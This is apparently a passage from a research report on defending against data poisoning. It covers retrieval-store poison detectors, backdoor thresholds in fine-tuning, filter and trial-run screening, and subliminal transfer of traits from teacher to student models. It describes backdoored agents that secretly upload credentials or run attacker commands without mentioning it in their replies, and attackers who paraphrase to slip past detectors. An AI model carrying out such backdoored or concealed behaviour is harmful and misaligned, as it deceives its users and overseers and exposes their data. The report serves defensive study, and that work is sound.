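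A document flagged by CleanBase is still about 50 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random from this store, which has a 0.019% chance. A document flagged by DataSentinel is barely more likely to be poisoned than a random one.

Precision could be far higher on the smallest store, SciFact, which has 5,183 scientific documents. If 500 poisoned documents were added, CleanBase would raise about five false alarms and 500 correct ones, based on its error rates on SciFact. But nearly 9% of the store would then be poisoned, which is unlikely in practice.

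Jin and colleagues reply that false alarms do little harm because, if the system loses one clean page about a topic, another can often supply the answer. On ordinary questions, the retriever found an average of 53.9% of the relevant documents before cleaning and 53.6% after.

Answering those questions may not have required the deleted documents, so the researchers ran a harder test. They sampled up to 500 clean documents per store that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a model write a question about each. The retriever found the source document for 93.8% of these questions before cleaning and 85.0% afterwards. The similarity between the system's answers and the reference answers fell only from 83.4 to 82.8, on a scale where 100 means identical in meaning.

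This is weaker support than it seems, because most of the sampled documents were ones that PromptGuard had wrongly flagged and CleanBase had kept. On HotpotQA, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 57.5% of the clean documents and CleanBase 4.0%, so only about one question in 15 concerned a document that CleanBase had deleted. A fair test would use only clean documents that CleanBase wrongly flagged. CleanBase also deletes whole cliques, which removes the most similar documents together, so any replacement has to come from outside the clique.

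### What changes when a model wrote the store

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on stores of Wikipedia passages, financial texts, arguments and scientific documents. None of these texts were written by a model for use in the stores, so we can only infer how CleanBase would perform on the support company's summaries.

Harmless cliques would probably be more common, because the assistant writes every summary in the same style and hundreds of them describe the same login problem. Suppose the links in the store have an average similarity of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The threshold is then 0.925. If the login summaries have similarities of about 0.95, many of them will form cliques, and CleanBase will flag them.

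If all the summaries are very similar, the method can instead flag nothing, even when the store contains poisoned documents. With a mean similarity of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 1.025. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so no link passes. Anyone who runs the method on uniform text should check the threshold before taking an empty result as a sign that the store is clean.

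A single poisoned summary forms no clique in either case. A clique may form later if the assistant repeats the false claim in several answers and the system saves them. CleanBase could then find the clique, but only after customers had received the bad advice.

The summarising step might also help the defender. If an attacker opens five differently worded tickets that make the same false claim, the assistant may reduce them to five similar summaries, undoing the attacker's paraphrasing. But that similarity would make the poisoned summaries look more like the harmless cliques.

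The company could measure all this on a copy of its store. It would add groups of one, three and five false summaries on known topics, run the detector, and count how many false summaries it catches and how many approved ones it flags. A separate threshold for each topic might reduce false alarms, but this also needs testing.

### Contradictions and prior knowledge

Some detectors run only when someone asks a question, and check only the documents the retriever returns. If a detector wrongly removes a document, that document is missing from one answer but remains in the store. These detectors can also use the question and the other retrieved documents as evidence.

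*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first re-embeds the 50 retrieved documents with a second model, groups them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes documents whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. The third has a language model answer the question without any documents, then removes documents that strongly contradict its answer, unless there is evidence of a genuine update.

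The first two checks reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. Checking the match with the question was enough to reduce it to 4% on Natural Questions.

An attacker can easily evade that check by paraphrasing the question instead of repeating it. With paraphrasing, an average of 4.97 of the five poisoned documents still reached the top 50, and the check removed almost none of them. Attack success with the first two checks rose to 32%. Adding the third check lowered it to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

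The matching check would work poorly for some model-written stores. If a store like Purdue's puts each question before its resolution, a clean record whose question exactly matches a new user's question looks like a PoisonedRAG document.

The first check removes a lot of clean text. In the paraphrasing test on Natural Questions, it removed about 17 of the 50 retrieved documents per question, and only about 2.5 of those 17 were poisoned. Munir and colleagues expected the second embedding model to make the check stronger, but attack success did not change significantly when they used the retriever's own model instead.

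The third check depends on what the model learned in training. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. The check returned no verdict on any of them, so it neither removed clean documents nor helped against poison. The support assistant's model was probably never trained on the address of the company's password page, so this check could not protect the assistant. Comparing documents with the company's manuals might work better.

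Another approach compares the retrieved documents with one another. ReliabilityRAG has a model answer the question from each document separately, then looks for a set of answers that don't contradict one another. A contradiction shows that at least one document is wrong, but not which one. Jin and colleagues tested their own implementation of ReliabilityRAG on Natural Questions with documents containing a plain command, and it lowered attack success only from 95% to 85%. Without a defence, 95% of the documents the retriever returned were poisoned, so the poisoned answers had plenty of support.

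### A changed value in otherwise intact text

The support company's lookalike web address is an especially difficult case because everything else in the summary may be correct. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested this kind of change with a detector that combines five signals:

- phrases typical of injected commands or contradictions
- odd formatting, such as many capital letters or suspicious repetition
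- contradictions between the two halves of a document
- contradictions between retrieved documents
- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved documents

The contradiction checks use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. NLI is a noisy signal here. Giri and colleagues found that their model gave almost the maximum contradiction score to texts that were only about different things.

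The detector produces a poison score $P$. The system combines this with $F$, which measures how well the documents support the generated answer, and $C$, which measures how well they agree with one another:

$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1-P).$$

The system rejects an answer if $T$ is below 0.5. $P$ can change the total by at most 0.25, so a clearly poisoned set could pass if the other scores were high. The system therefore reduces $T$ further when $P$ is above 0.7. For example, if $T = 0.59$ and $P = 0.9$, $T$ falls to 0.43 and the system rejects the answer.

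Giri and colleagues altered documents in four ways and measured how many of the poisoned cases the system caught. They used 40 rules for writing secure software and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Change to the document | Caught, TruthfulQA | Caught, secure-coding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added a command | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53.3% | 0% |
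| Added a false qualification | 20.0% | 0% |
| Swapped a name or number | 0% | 58.3% |

Swapping a value adds no command, leaves the formatting intact, and hardly changes the embedding, and the two halves of the document still agree. Only the comparison with other documents can help detect the swap, and only if one of them gives the correct value. Giri and colleagues think the system caught some of the swaps in the secure-coding rules because a changed identifier conflicted with other rules.

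The 58.3% is imprecise because it represents seven of only 12 poisoned cases. The system also flagged 17 of 68 clean cases. The TruthfulQA percentages are imprecise too, since each run had only about 15 poisoned cases. They may also understate the detector's ability, because a case counted as missed even when the retriever had not returned the poisoned document.

The threshold needs recalibrating whenever the answering model changes. Mixed attacks on TruthfulQA produced no false alarms with Llama 3.3 70B, but with Qwen 3.5 35B about three in four alarms were false. Qwen's answers were phrased more cautiously, which lowered the score for how well the documents supported them. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the system was right 73% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 85% it would have achieved by calling every case clean.

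To catch the lookalike address, the company would do better to extract every web address from a summary and compare each one with a list of the company's real addresses. This check would not depend on the wording, but it would catch only the kinds of value that someone had thought to list.

### Attention and confidence

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, look inside the answering model. While a language model writes, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Ren and colleagues add up the weights for each retrieved document, divide by the document's length and convert the results into shares $w_1,\dots,w_K$. They then calculate the entropy, which is low when a few documents receive most of the attention:

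$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \ln w_k.$$

If five documents receive equal attention, the entropy is about 1.61. If one receives 80% and the others 5% each, it is about 0.78.

Poisoned documents tended to receive a disproportionate share of attention. The detector, D-SCAN, is a simple classifier trained on this entropy and related measures. Its AUROC on three sets of questions was 0.83–0.93 when the model answered each question ten times and 0.80–0.88 when it answered once. It also worked when the attack failed to change the answer, so it could detect poison before it did any damage.

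These tests used only the PoisonedRAG attack, with two poisoned documents among five, and equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases. The questions required facts from several documents, which spreads attention in clean cases. If only one summary in the support store describes an obscure export format, the model will probably focus on that summary even when it is correct. Like probes, D-SCAN needs access to the model's internals.

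Ren and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was more confident when it gave poisoned answers, so a detector that looks for uncertainty would miss them. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) used the same model but attributed some of its detections to greater uncertainty. Levi's test flags unusually high or low values, which seems safer until someone explains why the two results differ.

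Levi also tested whether a defender needs to know which question the attacker is targeting. He had the model summarise sets of five documents and checked whether the summary's embedding, the model's uncertainty or its internal activations differed from those for clean sets. Without the targeted question, the method missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned sets, about 19.5%, and it missed the same number when the model was given the question. A defender might therefore be able to check groups of documents before anyone asks about them. But the method needs trusted documents on the same subject for comparison, and Levi did not measure its false positive rate.

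In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across the retrieved documents, then run a second check to confirm that influence. These words can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted, which helps staff trace a bad answer back to its source.

### Agreement among retrieved documents

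A defender can also assume that most retrieved documents are honest and look for those that disagree with the majority. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate encoder, a model that turns the question and a document into a vector. It measures how much each document changes the vector for the question alone, then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. The remainder should reflect the document's particular claims.

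The method then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents' vectors. A few extreme vectors move the median much less than they would move an average. The method scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, removes those that are too far away, and passes at most half of the retrieved documents to the model.

With one poisoned document among ten, the filter cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 38% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across three models, three datasets and three attacks, the success rate never exceeded 11%. The filter sometimes lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86% to 72%, although Mistral-7B's stayed at 82%.

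Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but had no access to the encoder. These attackers raised attack success on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. An attacker who could query the encoder might do better, but the researchers leave that case open.

They prove that the method removes all the poison if clean documents lie close together, poisoned ones lie far enough from them, and fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. The second condition doesn't hold for every false statement, as they acknowledge. The importance of the third can be seen in one term of the proof, which concerns the stability of the centre. For $k$ retrieved documents, of which $k'$ are poisoned, the term is

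$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two clean documents. With ten documents, the multiplier is 1.25 for one poisoned document, 2.5 for three and 5 for four. At five, the denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

Similarly, in the experiments, attack success stayed below 14% with up to two poisoned documents among ten. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. This is a serious limit because PoisonedRAG normally plants five documents per question, which is half of a set of ten. CleanBase, by contrast, can find a group of five poisoned documents but not one planted alone.

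When a system saves its own answers to the retrieval store, wrong documents can also outnumber correct ones without an attack. Suppose the support assistant has answered a question about the export format wrongly six times, and the system has saved every answer. The retriever returns all six along with the one correct manual page. Because the six saved answers agree with one another, the filter treats the manual page as the outlier and removes it.

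## How are poisoned examples found in a fine-tuning corpus?

A few dozen poisoned training examples among tens of thousands can be enough to change a model, whereas poisoned documents in a retrieval store have to compete with correct ones whenever someone asks a question. The support company therefore needs to know how many poisoned examples its filter can miss before they change the model.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

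Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the main experiment on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

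The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A shift test on the whole corpus would almost certainly miss such a small share.

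Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A filter should easily find hundreds of random tokens in a row. The experiment shows how few poisoned documents a model needs to learn a behaviour, but it doesn't show that 250 of them would get past a competent defender.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, it did so more than 80% of the time, whether the corpus held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For $k$ poisoned examples in a corpus of $n$,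 they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}.$$

The constants are too coarse to predict exact counts, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well. Under this formula, though, an attacker would need only about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach the same 80% success rate in a corpus 100 times larger.

Later experiments also found thresholds, but some were much higher. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) fine-tuned models to comply with requests that contain a trigger word. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an agent to do its normal work but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned a model's initial training, then trained it on clean data to become an agent that runs commands on a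 computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | From scratch, 600M–13B parameters | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Compliance | Fine-tuning, 1B–8B parameters | About 50 |
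| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload of credentials | Fine-tuning, 4B parameters | Never worked below 750, often worked from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command | From scratch, 4B parameters | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts, about 500,000 on 10.5% |

(The last row counts a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The 1.4% comes from a single training run.)

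The number of poisoned examples an attack needs therefore varies. More complex behaviours seem to need more, and the training settings also matter. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, the number needed for GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. The model matters too. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor meant to cause misclassification worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B.

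The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data is strongest for the simple behaviours. Pallakonda and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 161 training runs, but they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment.

If an attack needs $m$ poisoned examples and the attacker places $k$, a filter has to catch more than a share

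$$1 - \frac{m}{k}$$

of them. Suppose $m$ is 50. Against an attacker who places 60 examples, catching a fifth is enough. Against one who places 1,000, the filter has to catch over 95%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost all the poison. That is true if the attacker can add far more than the attack needs. The support company can make its filter's job easier by limiting how many training examples can come from one customer.

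If the filter misses poisoned examples, later clean training may not remove the backdoor they create. In one test, Souly and colleagues reduced the success of the language-switching backdoor to below 30% by training further on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, but they knew which behaviour to correct. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived three stages of ordinary clean training.

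### Does a poisoned teacher pass its poison on?

If a poisoned model writes training data for its successor, the successor could learn the same behaviour. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. Some of these examples planted a false fact or a biased opinion, and others created a backdoor. They then gave the poisoned models ordinary queries and counted how many answers contained the poison.

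Liang and colleagues describe the result as less than 0.1% of the synthetic data, but their tables show up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.10% for one method of planting a false fact. Even 1.10% is low compared with the 84% of targeted questions to which the same model gave the attacker's answer.

The main reason is that few of the queries used to generate synthetic data concern the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of the queries in large public collections did. A model trained to praise a certain politician has no occasion to do so when asked for help with algebra. The attacker can't change this by adding more poison to the teacher's training data, because someone else chooses the queries.

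If a share $q$ of the prompts is about the subject and the teacher gives the attacker's answer to a share $s$ of those, about $q \times s$ of the synthetic data will be poisoned. With $q = 0.24\%$, at most 24 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, which is below the thresholds in the table. But a support desk's prompts cover a narrow range of subjects. If 5% of them are about passwords and the teacher has learned a false address for the password page, up to 500 of the 10,000 examples could contain that address.

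Liang and colleagues also found that an attacker can design poison that defeats this protection. They counted only visible poison, so they would not have detected a trait that passes through clean-looking examples.

### Classifiers and model judges

The simplest way to screen a corpus is to have a trained classifier or a language model read each example and decide whether it looks poisoned. This works only if the poison is recognisable in a single example. The classifier or model can recognise an answer that helps with a harmful request, but it can't tell that a password-reset address is false unless it has the real one to compare.

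Hu and colleagues found that inconspicuous poison can be effective. Some of their documents imitated conversations in which an agent runs the attacker's command. Others described the command in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software change. When the trigger was a common kind of file path, the attack's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% with the imitated conversations and 92.7% with the technical writing. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective technical documents.

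A judge can also look for patterns across examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a version in which GPT-5.1-mini reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and removes every example that matches one. This could reveal that 60 answers recommend the same unfamiliar address, although poison that leaves no visible theme would go undetected.

A classifier needs clean training data of its own. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the data used to train a defensive classifier made it miss 73% of harmful queries that contained the attacker's trigger.

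False alarms usually do less harm here than in a retrieval store. Suppose a corpus of 11,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and a judge catches 40 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 110 clean examples, so nearly three in four alarms are false. The company can delete all 150, since losing 1% of its clean data will hardly affect the model. But it should check what the deleted examples have in common. If most of them are about the obscure export format, the filter is removing the rare content that the model is already most likely to lose.

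### SafeTune

In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) tested example-level filtering on hardware code, which describes circuits. Engineers can fine-tune a language model to write this code from plain-language requests. An attacker who poisons the training data can make the model add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, when a request contains certain wording.

SafeTune filters both halves of each training example:

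- For the request, it generates several paraphrases, and a classifier scores the embedding of each for risk. The version with the lowest score goes into the training data. The classifier learned from scores based on suspicious keywords and similar clues.
- For the code, it draws a graph of how data moves through the circuit. A neural network trained on examples with and without Trojans estimates the probability that the graph contains one, and the system discards the example if the probability is above a threshold.

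After training, the system can also paraphrase users' requests to try to remove the trigger. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on five kinds of circuit.

| Circuit | No defence | Filtered training data | Paraphrased requests | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UART (serial communication) | 100% | 100% | 36% | 20% |
| PIC (microcontroller) | 80% | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| AES (encryption) | 100% | 88% | 28% | 28% |
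| RSA (encryption) | 96% | 92% | 12% | 28% |
| SRAM (memory) | 96% | 96% | 48% | 16% |
| Average | 94% | 90% | 41% | 33% |

(The averages come from the five rows. The paper's text gives 91% for filtering and 37% for paraphrasing.)

Filtering the training data barely helped. It prevented about five attacks, assuming the 125 test prompts were divided evenly among the circuits. For a second model, CodeLlama-13B, filtering lowered attack success from 96% to 94%. Most of the improvement came from paraphrasing requests, which is an input filter. Paraphrasing works when the trigger is a particular wording, but it did almost nothing for the PIC circuits.

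Rezakhani and colleagues don't report the filter's error rates, so it's unclear why it failed. It may have missed most of the poison, or it may have caught most of it and left enough for the attack to work. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned and the filter caught 80%, 60 would remain, which would have been enough in some of the fine-tuning experiments above.

Rezakhani and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.1 expand 70 known Trojans into 2,500 attack examples, so the examples were less varied than 2,500 separate Trojans would be. They used separate examples to train the classifier, fine-tune the models and test them, but variants of the same Trojan may have ended up in all three sets. If so, the filter had an easier task than finding a new Trojan, which makes its weak result more worrying. The support company should keep all variants of a known attack in the same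 set when it tests its own filter.

### Outliers in the model's representations

A detector can also look for examples that a model represents unusually, even if their text looks normal. The classic method is the spectral signature, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists their work among defences that remove suspicious examples before training.

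The method runs every example through a model and records an internal vector $h_i$ for each. It subtracts the average vector $\bar h$ and stacks the results in a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the examples vary most. The score of each example is its squared projection on that direction:

$$s_i = \left((h_i - \bar h) \cdot v\right)^2.$$

The method flags the examples with the highest scores. It relies on the poisoned examples sharing a feature that the model represents strongly and that accounts for more of the variation in the corpus than any other feature.

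That second condition is hard to meet with little poison. Suppose the poisoned examples lie 6 units from the clean ones along some direction, and the clean examples have a variance of 1 along it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the corpus is poisoned, the total variance in that direction is

$$1 + 36\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

The variance along the poison direction is 2.7 with 5% poison and 1.2 with 0.5%. If the difference between login and billing tickets produces a variance of 2 in another direction, the top singular vector points towards the poison only in the 5% case. With 0.5% poison, it points along the difference between topics, and the method flags the most typical login or billing tickets.

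The company could calculate the scores separately for each topic. If all 50 poisoned examples are among 500 examples about passwords, they make up 10% of that group, and the variance in their direction rises to 4.2. But an attacker could spread the poison across topics.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested anomaly detectors and other filters on fine-tuning data. Their attacker contributes examples that make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. Each poisoned example is an ordinary request for a maths or coding question, followed by such a question.

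The best detector, an anomaly detection method called CVDD, reached an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. A detector would get about this score if a corpus had 100 poisoned examples and it flagged 100 examples, 38 of them poisoned.

Furukawa and Oprea also describe a setting in which the attacker only chats with the provider's model. The provider saves the conversations for training, so its own model has written the poisoned answers. This is close to the support company's situation. Such answers may be even harder to distinguish from clean ones with an outlier detector, because the same model wrote both.

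### Unusual loss

Fine-tuning already computes the loss, which is high when the model assigns an answer low probability and could therefore reveal odd examples. Dividing an answer's loss by its number of tokens makes long and short answers comparable. (Perplexity, also a common measure, is $e$ raised to the power of this average.) Loss-based detectors assume that poisoned text is less predictable than clean text, or that the model learns it at a different speed.

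A short insertion may barely change an answer's average loss. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens with an average loss of 2, and an attacker replaces ten of them with tokens that have an average loss of 8. The answer's average rises only from 2.0 to 2.3. Liang and colleagues therefore averaged perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and flagged examples where it jumped suddenly.

With a three-token window, the detector caught 87.2% of the most conspicuous insertions but only 29.2% of better disguised ones, and it flagged 13.6% of clean examples. A seven-token window lowered the false positive rate to 4.8%, but the detector then caught only 40.8% of the most conspicuous insertions and 11.6% of the disguised ones. If 0.5% of a corpus were poisoned, about 3% of the examples flagged with the three-token window would be poisoned, even if every insertion were the most conspicuous kind.

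At the support desk, a lookalike web address would probably have a high loss the first time it appeared in training, but so would a real address, an error code or a customer's name. After the model had trained on dozens of examples containing the false address, the loss on it would fall, and it would look like any other fact in the corpus.

The total training loss is an even weaker indicator of whether an attack has worked. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture of data and changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The final losses differed by less than 0.007, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

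### Trial training runs

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender can use this advantage by doing a trial run, which means training a small, disposable model on the new corpus and testing its behaviour before training the real one. The defender can also train a second model without the new examples and compare the two. A trial run can catch poison that looks ordinary, but only if the trial model learns the hidden behaviour and the tests reveal it.

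A small model may not learn a backdoor that a larger one would, although in the gibberish experiment models of all sizes responded to about the same number of documents. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Results can also vary with the random seed, as they did across the four seeds in *SilentCall*. If an attack succeeds in half of all runs, a single run will miss it half the time, and three runs will all miss it about 13% of the time.

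Standard benchmarks are poor tests for a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Pallakonda and colleagues also found no trace of their backdoor in 18 benchmarks. Reading the agent's replies didn't help either, because at the model's most predictable setting they never mentioned the upload, so a tester has to examine the agent's actions.

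High-temperature probing worked better. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and a higher setting makes it more likely to show behaviour that normally appears only after a trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, one poisoned agent attempted the upload on 1.28% of ordinary requests, so a tester would need about 230 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An extra round of training lowered the rate to 0.66%, which would require about 450 requests. The tester must still recognise the behaviour as malicious, which is easier when a command sends credentials to an unknown address than when a support answer is slightly wrong.

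Pallakonda and colleagues probed finished models from an untrusted publisher, so they didn't measure how well a trial run would screen a corpus. Testing is also harder when the trigger is not a phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers models that produce biased content whenever they do a certain kind of task. An auditor who knows neither the task nor the content has no trigger phrase to insert or remove.

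If the trial model behaves badly, the company still has to find the examples responsible. It can split the corpus in half and train a model on each part, but this can fail if neither half contains enough poisoned examples for the attack to work. Suppose the corpus contains 80 poisoned examples and the attack needs 50. A random split puts about 40 in each half, so both models will probably behave normally. Splitting the corpus by customer account or by the model version that wrote the examples is more likely to keep the poisoned examples together.

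## Can generated training data look clean and still pass on a harmful trait?

Generated training data can look clean and still pass on a harmful trait, at least when the model that generated it (the teacher) and the model trained on it (the student) start from the same weights. The student can then pick up the teacher's preference from text that never mentions it, and a filter that checks every example will find nothing to remove. Most of the evidence concerns harmless traits, such as a favourite animal, and researchers disagree about how far the effect extends.

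### How subliminal learning works

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. A system prompt (the model's standing instructions) tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
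2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that, in the original study, students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also carried traits. Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher fine-tuned to misbehave in general, and its numbers passed the misbehaviour on even after a filter had removed those with negative associations. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1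 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it: one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided both models started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

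$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta.$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. The subject of the input doesn't matter, so the argument also holds for lists of numbers. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the difference between their outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the argument fails.

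The theorem covers only part of the evidence. It concerns a single small step and assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but the cat-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Blank and colleagues explain this case by proposing that the prompt acts like a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations, which the student learns to imitate. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear.

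### Faithful paraphrases

Support companies may train on text that a model has reworded, as the Purdue team did with its staff's resolutions. Gisler and colleagues tested whether rewording alone can pass on a preference. Their teachers were GPT-4.1 nano with and without a prompt about loving an animal, and each paraphrased 1,000 sentences per dataset. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. They trained fresh copies of the model on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher.

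Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others criticised the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins ugly. The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose that animal when trained on the animal lover's paraphrases than on the neutral teacher's.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences critical of the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
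| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. After training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the critical sentences, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could be due to chance. Slanted paraphrases probably don't explain it either. A second judge rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found seven dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the criticism. No people rated the paraphrases, however, so subtler differences may remain.

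The sentences critical of dolphins were a weak test of whether opposing content can block the effect, because training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of them did not make the student like dolphins any less. Text in which a model argues for an opinion might influence a student more than paraphrases do.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a low-cost fine-tuning method that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

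$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

With 10,000 examples, Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt: one student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context.

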